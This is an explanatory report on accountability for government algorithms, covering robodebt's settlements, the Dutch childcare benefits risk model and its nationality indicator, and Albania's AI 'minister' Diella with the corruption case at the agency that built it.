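The government settled the Amato case in November 2019 and accepted a Federal Court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed. People who had received robodebts started a class action the same month. Six months later the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the government promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, the government settled the class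 action for a further A$112 million.

That settlement came before the royal commission had shown what officials knew. Lawyers for the victims went back to court with the new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay much more. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The deal shares A$475 million among about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, and brings the scheme's cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion. The company that financed the class action has since gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

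The money comes from taxpayers, and the penalties for individuals have been light by comparison. The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but they will not face prosecution. It cleared three other senior officials, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, along with Morrison. The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) complained that no minister had been held accountable. By Bovens's definition of accountability, that is too strong, because ministers had to explain themselves publicly under oath to a royal commission that judged them severely, and reputational damage counts as a consequence. But this accountability came years late, and only after voters had changed the government.

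Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had agreed to a repayment plan, but in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, and she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. She told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising" (*Revealed*, Canberra Daily, 2026).

Victims should receive their compensation before the end of 2026. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, so that they would not reduce anyone's Centrelink benefits.

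## What did the algorithm do in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

The algorithm chose which applications for childcare benefit Dutch officials would check by hand. Officials decided who had committed fraud and calculated the debts, a calculation that software made in robodebt. They applied a rule, which judges upheld for years, that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. But the algorithm gave parents who were not Dutch a higher risk score, so it helped determine to whom officials applied the rule. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the Tax Administration wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018.

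### A small mistake and a whole year's benefit

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study pay a registered childcare provider, and the state covers part of the cost, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. The Tax Administration's benefits division pays the money in advance to about 583,000 households and settles the exact amount after the year ends.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000 and a mother on a low income is entitled to 96% of it, or €14,400. She has to pay the remaining €600 but pays only €500. If the division had based her benefit on the €14,900 the provider received, she would have owed €96. Until October 2019, the division could instead reject her whole claim and demand all €14,400 back. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, described this practice in a letter to parliament dated 8 December 2021 (Ministerie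 van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*). A richer family that had received €5,000 in benefits would have owed €5,000 for the same shortfall.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), if the division had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically marked them as guilty of intent or gross negligence. Parents with that mark could not get a repayment plan suited to their income. According to *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, parents could also lose the plan because staff at the national debt collection centre took a ticked box to mean proven fraud, when it only meant that someone should look at the case again.

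One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, received a letter telling her to repay €125,000. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, quoted her in *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) as saying that the "lachende moeder" (laughing mother) was no longer there.

### How staff built and trained the model

The benefits division used its risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. Van Huffelen explained how the model worked in an earlier *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 26 November. Staff gave it thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, with a few dozen facts about each, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The model looked for facts that distinguished the two groups. If, for example, officials had found mistakes in 30% of the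 applications where the childcare was more than ten kilometres from home, but in only 10% of the others, a long distance would raise the risk score of a new application.

Each month, before the division paid out, the program combined these indicators into a score between 0 and 1 for every application. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Caseworkers checked the applications with the highest scores. The division said that in principle they checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest, but the number depended on how many caseworkers were free. So the threshold was higher in months with fewer staff, and nobody had to decide how many correct applications it was fair to delay to find one with a mistake.

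The officials' decisions on flagged applications became new training examples, and some of those decisions were wrong. Van Huffelen admitted that officials cut benefits they should have left alone when parents did not send a document or the division failed to record it properly. Such a case could then become a training example of an incorrect application and raise the scores of similar parents. The division also added some randomly chosen applications to the training data, which would have reduced the problem without removing it.

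The division made the problem worse by keeping a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence and checking by hand every application or change they submitted. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, according to Enbergs and colleagues, and until 2019 staff used data from it to train and test the risk models. Checking the same people more often produced more findings against them, and those findings helped determine whom the model selected next.

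### How nationality entered the score

One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. Van Huffelen said staff had included it because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the forms, and because the so-called Bulgarian fraud was in the news while they were building the model. In that fraud, a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

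Neither reason justifies using the indicator. Parents who struggle with a form need help with it, and the division later put clearer guidance on its website, including in other languages. An organised gang committed the fraud, and citizenship is a poor predictor of gang membership.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model's scorecards, which list the points for each indicator. Its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, explained that citizenship was also the wrong thing to measure. Foreigners can claim the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so the division had a legitimate reason to check residence status, but the model had no indicator for it. The authority found that using citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory.

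The scorecards also show that a Dutch citizen with a second nationality, such as Moroccan, counted as Dutch and got the same points for nationality as any other citizen. This contradicts the common account, given by Bouwmeester among others, that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. Second nationality did play a part in the investigations of group fraud.

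The division removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. By then the model's data included many correct applications from people who were not Dutch. The division did not remove the indicator for being unfair, although a deputy ombudsman had questioned it as early as 2013.

The division also did not look at whom the model was selecting. Van Huffelen found that staff had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money it brought in, but had not thought enough about its purpose or overall results. In November 2019 an advisory committee asked for a profile of the parents with the 1,000 highest scores in one month. They were disproportionately people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with an income below €20,000. Van Huffelen attributed part of this to the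 benefit itself, since poorer families receive the largest amounts, but said she could not rule out bias.

### What caseworkers and parents could see

The caseworker who received a flagged file knew neither its score nor why the program had selected it. They checked the application against the law and could ask for a single document or complete records over a long period. During the check, the division paid nothing on a new application, sometimes for months. If the parent already received the benefit and had asked for more, it kept paying the old amount but withheld the increase.

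A human caseworker made every decision and could approve the application, but could not tell whether the file had been selected because the childcare was far from home or because the mother was not Dutch. Without knowing the reason, the caseworker could not notice that the selection was unfair.

Parents knew even less. Amnesty International reports that when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the division often did not answer. It also reports that parents, journalists and politicians could not get useful information about the model. Amnesty called the result a "black hole of accountability". It blamed this on the system being a black box, whose own users could not see how it worked, and on its changing as it learned from new examples, without a programmer writing each change.

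The model's opacity explains why nobody could tell a mother why she was selected, but not why nobody told her which document was missing. The caseworker had her file and the legal requirements, and could have written to her or phoned. That part of the secrecy came from how officials treated parents, and a fully transparent model would not have ended it.

Parliament also had trouble getting access to the model. When members asked for it in October 2021, van Huffelen replied that she could not hand over an IT system that did not convert into readable documents at the push of a button. She instead sent more than 70 documents about it, but could not guarantee that they were complete. The division had already stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the caseworkers for a backlog of objections and complaints. It made the stop permanent in July 2020 because the model did not comply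 with privacy law.

### The group fraud investigations

Many of the accusations came from other work by the Tax Administration. In 2013 it set up a team called CAF to find people who organised fraud on behalf of others, such as the owner of a childcare agency who invented hours of care. If the team suspected an agency, the division could decide to check the parents who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the division for disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families after one of these investigations.

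Officials also used nationality deliberately, without a statistical model. From July 2013 an official requested monthly counts of applications by nationality, to see whether any group was suddenly more active. In one case, after a fraud warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the division retrieved information on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials recorded the nationalities of the parents at a suspect agency, including second nationalities, as a possible sign that they belonged to one organised group. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this discriminatory too. It could not establish whether the counts were made every month, because the official had deleted them, citing privacy rules.

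The risk model had a supporting role in these investigations. The Tax Administration told the data protection authority that CAF sometimes looked up risk scores to see whether a suspect group contained many high ones. In December 2021 van Huffelen told parliament that CAF's cases had not involved the model. The government corrected this four months later in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, and called the wider use of the scores worrying. The authority's July 2020 report already contained the correct information.

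### How much of the harm came through the model

According to the benefits agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected almost 93,000 applications for a check, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. The childcare figure works out at roughly 325 a month. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. That percentage does not measure how often the model was right, because under the strict rules a missing document or a small unpaid sum was enough for officials to reduce or stop the benefit.

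The agency then compared 600 of the childcare files with 600 others that staff had checked simply because the benefit was high.

| | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff telephoned the parent or a third party, such as the childcare provider | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff marked the parent's later applications for manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
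| The government later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row excludes 100 files in each group that the researchers picked because the parents were recognised victims. Among the rest, parents selected by the model were no more likely to become recognised victims than parents whom staff selected by the size of the benefit. Officials were careless with both groups. The law required them to send a reminder and wait before stopping a benefit, but they usually sent none, and in some procedures they stopped the benefit on the day they sent it.

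The agency was examining its own conduct, though two outside professors checked the method and results. It did not examine whether individual decisions were right or whether the model had selected the right people. Its comparison shows that once a file reached a caseworker, how it had got there made little difference. The model could still have selected the wrong people, and the profile of the highest scores suggests that it selected a disproportionate number of poor and foreign parents.

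Of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 were also recognised victims. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. On these figures, the model selected fewer than a third of the recognised victims, and some of those may have got into trouble for another reason. None of these totals is final, since they count only people who applied and whose cases officials had assessed.

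The label of intent or gross negligence is the clearest evidence that the rules caused the harm. Officials gave the label in 12% of the childcare cases the model had selected, but in fewer than 1% of the rent cases it had selected. According to the agency, this is probably because a debt above a certain amount sometimes led directly to the label, and childcare debts were larger.

### The judges who upheld the rule

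Few parents contested a decision, although objecting often worked. The 93,000 checks led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals to a court. In the sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, 67 parents objected or asked for a review, and the division conceded to 46 of them.

The courts gave little help to parents who lost their objection. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted the division's view that the law required it to reclaim everything. It then held that the division could take the parent's circumstances into account. The law had not changed, so the judges could have adopted this milder reading earlier. The model was irrelevant to this failure, because the judges were deciding how much a parent had to repay, not why the division had opened her file.

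### What officials said about risk selection

The clearest official assurance before the scandal was about nationality, and it was wrong. In 2017 the data protection authority received tips that the division was recording second nationalities and checking foreign parents more often. The Tax Administration replied in July that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check more closely.

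In April 2019 the director of the benefits division conceded that the first statement was incorrect and the second "not entirely complete". This understated the problem with the second statement, because the scorecards show that citizenship was raising risk scores when the Tax Administration wrote the letter. As for the first, in January 2020 the division's system still contained second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

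The division gave a more careful answer to the National Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into its risk profiles in February 2018. It said second nationality and migration background were not reasons for selection. That was true of the model, but a reader could easily have concluded that nationality did not count at all.

In these statements, the Tax Administration denied discrimination but did not claim that computers are impartial by nature. The denials had the same effect as a neutrality claim, because the Tax Administration was telling the body responsible for asking questions that there was nothing to ask about. The authority's records don't show whether the author of the 2017 letter knew that it was wrong. The Tax Administration is a large organisation, and the person who answers letters may never have seen a scorecard, but someone there had chosen the indicator and could have been asked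 about it.

The government continued to defend the model's neutrality after the scandal. In August 2021 it told Amnesty International that considering whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality. The government's best point was that the model ignored which foreign nationality a person had, so it did not rank Ghanaians below Swedes, but it still counted not being Dutch against both.

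### Did "the algorithm" become an excuse?

Ministers mostly played down the algorithm's role. In her 2021 letters, van Huffelen stressed that people, not the model, decided who was entitled to a benefit, and wrote that the harm came from applying the law in a way that was "in hindsight too strict". She was largely right about what caused the debts. But her account can also be an excuse, because it makes the selection of parents for checks look harmless. If the division searches hardest among poor and foreign parents, it will find most mistakes there, however fairly each caseworker reads the file.

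The story that an algorithm ruined thousands of families tends to come from critics and commentators. Bouwmeester describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated 26,000 people as frauds, which suggests that the software made the accusations. But his argument is about why parliament and the courts failed to restrain the government, and he finds that their weakness helped the scandal begin and last. The title of Amnesty's report, *Xenophobic Machines*, also emphasizes the machine, though the report says that the model was a small part of the scandal and did not cause all the harm.

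The two parliamentary inquiries blamed people and institutions. The first questioned ministers and officials under oath and delivered the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. Presenting the report, the committee's chair, Chris van Dam, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to make different choices and spare parents. The trade publisher Nextens summarised the verdict as a failure by the cabinet, the lower house, two ministries, the courts and the Tax Administration.

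The second inquiry asked how this could have happened. Its report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to how they treated citizens. The committee, made up of members of parliament, found that parliament had passed poor laws and then failed to repair them, and that politicians and journalists had together pushed for tougher action on fraud. The government had also expected fraud teams to bring in money, which gave officials a reason to find fraud where there was none.

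Risk profiling was one of the committee's main subjects, and the committee found that it had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. But the committee listed it alongside bad laws, budget cuts and passive judges, which supports the view that talk of a rogue algorithm hides political choices. Even if the division had picked the same number of files by lot, the mother who paid €500 instead of €600 would have owed €14,400 once her file was picked. If it had kept the model but changed the repayment rule, she would have owed €96.

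That is a good reason to treat the rule as the main cause, but the model also mattered. A lottery would not have singled out parents for being foreign, and the division broke the law when it did so, regardless of what those parents had to repay. The two causes were also partly linked, because officials who reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake created the examples from which the model learned.

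Blaming the cabinet, parliament, the courts and the Tax Administration together also makes it harder to hold any one of them accountable. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands therefore applies to the government as much as to its software.

### Resignation and compensation

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and stayed on as a caretaker government. Rutte won the election and formed another cabinet a year after resigning. In the debate after the resignation, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), one member argued that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem.

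A few politicians did lose their positions. Menno Snel, van Huffelen's predecessor, had resigned in December 2019 over his handling of the affair. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister until 2017, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party the day before the cabinet fell. Eric Wiebes, who had once run the Tax Administration, left the government at once instead of staying on as a caretaker. Public prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the Tax Administration. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, €2.75 million as head of the Tax Administration (Computable reported the amount). The fine was on his office, so in effect one part of the state paid another.

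The government promised parents at least €30,000 each, and more if they had lost more. The flat sum was meant to be paid quickly, but the individual assessments that followed were slow. Amnesty International found in 2021 that changing political demands and complicated procedures had delayed them, and that some parents would have to wait years. Amnesty also objected that the scheme paid nothing for the discrimination itself.

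Money could not undo some of the damage. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice", March 2025) described the lasting effects on children whom the authorities had taken into care from affected families, including damaged relationships with their parents.

The government has been slowest to decide what it owes people for its use of the model. Parents whom officials treated harshly after a check can apply for compensation, whatever led to the check. But in December 2024, more than four years after the data protection authority had found the model discriminatory, the benefits agency still called it an open question whether people should receive anything for being selected by the model.

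## What have AI ministers been appointed to do?

An AI official is a software system with a public title or seat. The best known is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a minister in September 2025. Australian and Dutch officials mostly defended their systems after people had complained, but Rama made his neutrality claim in advance. He promised that Albania's tenders, in which firms bid for public contracts, would be free of corruption. Fourteen months later, his government was still preparing to build the system needed to keep this promise.

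### From chatbot to minister

Diella went into service on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and services. By September, the Albanian Government had counted 972,000 interactions with it and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft.

Rama won a fourth term in May 2025 and presented his new cabinet on 11 September. Diella was to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and construction, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a briefing by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, quotes Rama's promise that procurement would be "100 percent free of corruption". Albania hopes to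 join the European Union by 2030, and the briefing notes that the EU has repeatedly named corruption as a key issue.

A week later Rama had a three-minute video shown to parliament during the debate on his government's programme. In it a woman in traditional dress declared that she had "no personal ambition or interests" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, Associated Press). Jakes quotes a similar video about serving citizens "impartially, transparently and tirelessly" (*Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, New York Times).

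The claim about personal interests was just as true when Diella only helped people find forms. The promise of procurement without corruption goes much further, because it is a prediction about everyone involved in a contract, including the officials who write the requirements and the firms that bid.

### Who answers for a virtual minister

On 15 September, President Bajram Begaj approved a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella. Article 2 of his decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella is therefore a minister in title only, with no vote in the cabinet, and Rama answers for it.

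Critics object that the constitution does not allow such a minister. According to DW, Article 100 requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj said that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way that no algorithm can be. The video shown to parliament included the reply that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" but of duties and accountability. This reply misses the point, because the objection is about responsibility rather than biology, and a chatbot would not be affected by dismissal.

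The decree gives the government a better reply. If Diella is not legally a member of the cabinet, its appointment does not break the rule about who can be one. But that would make "minister" only an honorary title, whereas Rama had announced a minister who would oversee every public purchase.

Article 2 names one responsible person, the prime minister, which makes it clearer than anything in the robodebt case, where ministers could point to cabinet or their departments. But a prime minister already answers for the whole government, and parliament is unlikely to bring one down over a badly judged tender. A firm that loses a contract unfairly needs to know which official approved the requirements and where it can appeal. Hazizaj said that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does.

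### What Diella does

A month after the appointment, DW found that Diella was still a smiling avatar giving simple answers on e-Albania. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was technically still a chatbot in February 2026.

The chatbot has some value. Jakes reports that online applications have replaced a system in which people paid bribes to get documents and appointments. But much of this improvement must come from the portal, which lets people apply without meeting an official, with or without an avatar to guide them.

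Jakes also reported in January 2026 that Diella would soon be able to summarise the bids for a tender and assess which bidder was best qualified. But in August the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The official description of the minister's mission covers access to public services, digital documents and the use of AI in critical sectors, but does not mention tenders.

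Rama has also given Diella a more openly political job. In October 2025 he announced that it was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for the 83 members of parliament from his Socialist Party. According to McCarthy Tétrault, their tasks include recording sessions, briefing members on what they missed and suggesting responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. Although the assistants have no personal interest in the debates, they would plainly work for one side.

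The government has published little about oversight. In October 2025, DW reported that it had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. The plan for procurement did include human review. As McCarthy Tétrault describes it, Diella would help at four stages:

1. drafting the terms of reference, which state what the government needs
2. specifying which firms are eligible to bid
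3. setting the maximum price
4. checking that each bidder's documents are complete and valid

A procurement expert would review the recommendations at every stage, and the system would keep a record so that others could trace how a decision was made.

### The procurement model of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, which the avatar introduced in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Under this model a specialised public body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, will plan and carry out purchases for government ministries and some other institutions. UNOPS, the United Nations agency that manages procurement and projects, is advising it. For the first time, the government was planning purchases through the operator while discussing the next year's budget.

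In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that under this model AI would analyse risk, prepare documents and help carry out the procedure. Each business would have a virtual file drawing on more than 40 public registers, so it would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices before making an offer. Diella would also supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices and the evaluation of bids.

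Almost none of this had happened yet. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. When the operator signed its six-month agreement with UNOPS, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). That probably means autumn 2027, since UNOPS was still helping the operator in November 2026.

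Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, that would handle several procurement processes. In *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, a report for the public broadcaster, Kokonozi (2026) calls Gjoni a virtual assistant. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* ("After Diella comes Gjoni"), Rama hoped that the two would convince people that winners deserve to win and losers to lose. He said that losing firms would be able to check each record of the process by hand, and that people would still make the decisions.

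This is a much more modest claim than the one he made in 2025. It also differs in emphasis from his statement in Paris a week earlier, when his aim was public procurement entirely with AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. The two statements are compatible if AI assists at every stage and a person approves the result. But someone who heard only the Paris statement could easily conclude that no official would be responsible for choosing the winner.

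### Where a tender can still go wrong

Suppose a ministry wants new software and three firms offer to supply it, for €1 million, €850,000 and €800,000. An official has required bidders to have completed five earlier contracts with the ministry, and only the most expensive firm has. The program evaluating the bids checks each firm's file against this requirement and rejects the two cheaper offers. It has treated the firms alike and nobody has bribed it, but the state pays €200,000 more than it needed to.

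This kind of corruption happens before any bid arrives, as do the first three of the plan's four stages. AI could help at these stages, because a program that compared thousands of tenders might flag a requirement that excludes every supplier but one, which a busy official could miss. That is a good reason to use it for risk analysis. Officials would still have to decide how suspicious a tender must look before someone investigates, as a benefits agency does when it sets a threshold, and they could ignore the program's warnings.

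Letting losing firms check the records, as promised, would help if the records show who wrote the requirement and who approved it. If they show only the scoring, the two cheaper firms will learn that the program scored them correctly, but not who was responsible for the requirement.

### The charges against the agency's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, brought a case involving AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. A court placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). They allege that the group used intimidation and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals, so that companies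 chosen in advance won the contracts.

In August 2026, IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that prosecutors allege kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

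The case is unresolved. When IntelliNews reported on it, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) covers the arrest later that month of a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of leading the group. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development.

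The charges bear on Rama's promise, though even if true they would not show that anyone had tampered with Diella. The alleged scheme relied on threats, and software that compares bids would record only that a firm had withdrawn, not that it had dropped its appeal out of fear. The agency whose leaders face the charges also runs e-Albania and controls Diella, so the people who could change the program are among those the public would most need to check. Jakes reports that the case has raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption.

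AKSHI is an office under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes, and the decree already makes Rama responsible for Diella. Neither Tirana Times nor IntelliNews lists Rama among the accused. When Jakes asked him about the two officials, he said, "We have to wait and see." That is a proper answer about their guilt, which a court must decide, but it leaves open whether anyone has independently examined the agency's control over the software since the arrests.

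### Rama's case for the project

Rama has argued that personal ties make fair government difficult in Albania. "We are a country where we are all related," he told Jakes. A program has no relatives, so using one could reduce one common source of favouritism. This is the most convincing part of his case, and it would apply equally to a program without an avatar.

He also says that procurement has already improved. In his November speech, published by the Media and Information Agency, he gave these figures:

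| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedures negotiated without a prior notice, 2025 | 2.4% | 31% in Albania in 2012 |
| Contracts with only one bid, 2025 | 23% | 32.3% in the EU |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the EU |

Rama also pointed out that SIGMA, a programme of the EU and the OECD that assesses public administration, had given Albanian procurement 81 out of 100, the highest score in the region. He compared a tender scandal to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones in the same year do not.

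These figures support the claim that the rules have become stricter, but they are not evidence that Diella helped, because it had no part in deciding tenders while most of the change took place. The figure for small firms also reflects an economy with few large ones, as Rama partly acknowledged. The measures could also miss what prosecutors allege at AKSHI, where they accuse three businessmen of helping the scheme through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders. A tender with one real bidder and one sham bidder counts as having two bids, so it would improve the statistics.

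Independent judgements are mixed. According to Jakes, a European Union report in November 2025 found some progress but also widespread corruption in sensitive areas. In December the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, credited Diella, the AI minister, with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but still called Albania's anti-corruption record problematic. It is hard to see how Diella could have had that effect when specialists could find no evidence that it was making or shaping those decisions. Jakes notes that nobody can measure how much corruption it has prevented.

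Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in the Western Balkans at King's College London, told Jakes that Diella is Rama's way of showing the EU that he takes its concerns seriously. Hoxhaj added that the government had not interfered in the investigation of AKSHI. Rama has similarly argued that the country, with all its shortcomings, is fighting corruption and that this is a good thing. The arrests are better evidence of that fight than the avatar, since independent prosecutors brought the case against officials in the prime minister's own administration.

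### The charge of distraction

Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention". The opposition argued about an avatar instead of debating the government's programme or its legitimacy. Opposition members already disputed the result of the May election. When the video played on 18 September, they banged on their desks, and the speaker closed the session after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

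The government got its programme through with very little debate. The opposition helped to bring this about, though its members later complained that the Socialists had cancelled the debate. Semini reports that they also accused the government of planning to use Diella to hide corruption, but didn't explain how. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. Prosecutors have made no such allegation about Diella itself, and a theatrical launch doesn't prove that Rama meant to conceal anything.

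The publicity has also worked against him. A corruption case at a small country's information agency would normally attract little attention abroad, but reporters in several countries covered this one because the agency had built Diella, the AI minister. The claim that Diella was neutral gave them a reason to look at the people behind the machine. On Diella's first anniversary, the news agency EFE noted the irony in a report that ABC Color published as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

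Rama has so far not blamed Diella for a bad decision, because it is not known to have made any. The risk is that once the new system is evaluating bids, a minister will answer a complaint by saying that an incorruptible program chose the winner, which would make the complaint harder to pursue. If the minister instead names the official who approved the choice, as the November model implies, Diella will be ordinary office software with an unusual presentation.

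### The actor whose face the government used

The woman in the costume is based on Anila Bisha, an actor with a career of almost 40 years. She was at home watching the cabinet being presented when she saw her likeness introduced as a minister. According to Shehu, Bisha says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She says nobody told her that the avatar would become a minister.

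Bisha asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her image and voice until it ruled, and she is seeking €1 million in moral damages. Her claim names the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama. The government denies misusing her likeness and replied that the claim "has no basis" and that the court should decide. The court scheduled a hearing on the suspension for 23 February 2026.

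Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, regards the dispute mainly as a question of personal data. A face and a voice count as personal data under Albanian law, and using them beyond the agreed purpose or period would breach it. The dispute will therefore depend on what the contract allowed. It has also shown one way to hold people accountable for an AI minister, since a court cannot question Diella about the use of Bisha's face but can demand an explanation from the people and bodies Bisha has named.

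### AI advisers, directors and candidates elsewhere

Other governments and politicians have given software a seat or tried to win one for it. These arrangements differ most in whether the software can vote.

| | Does it have a vote? | Who set it up? | Who can be removed if it errs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diella, Albania | No | Rama's government, through AKSHI | Rama, by parliament or voters, and the officials who run procurement |
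| Cabinet adviser, United Arab Emirates | No | The prime minister | The ministers and officials who act on its advice, but not by voters |
| Board member SKAI, Kazakhstan | Yes | The state's investment fund | The human directors, by the government |
| AI election candidates | Not directly | The people who stood for election | The human who holds the seat, at the next election |

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Ministers keep the votes, so they remain responsible for accepting or rejecting the advice. Outsiders would need to see that advice to judge whether a minister had good reasons for following or rejecting it. Emirati voters do not elect the cabinet,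 so ministers answer to the country's rulers.

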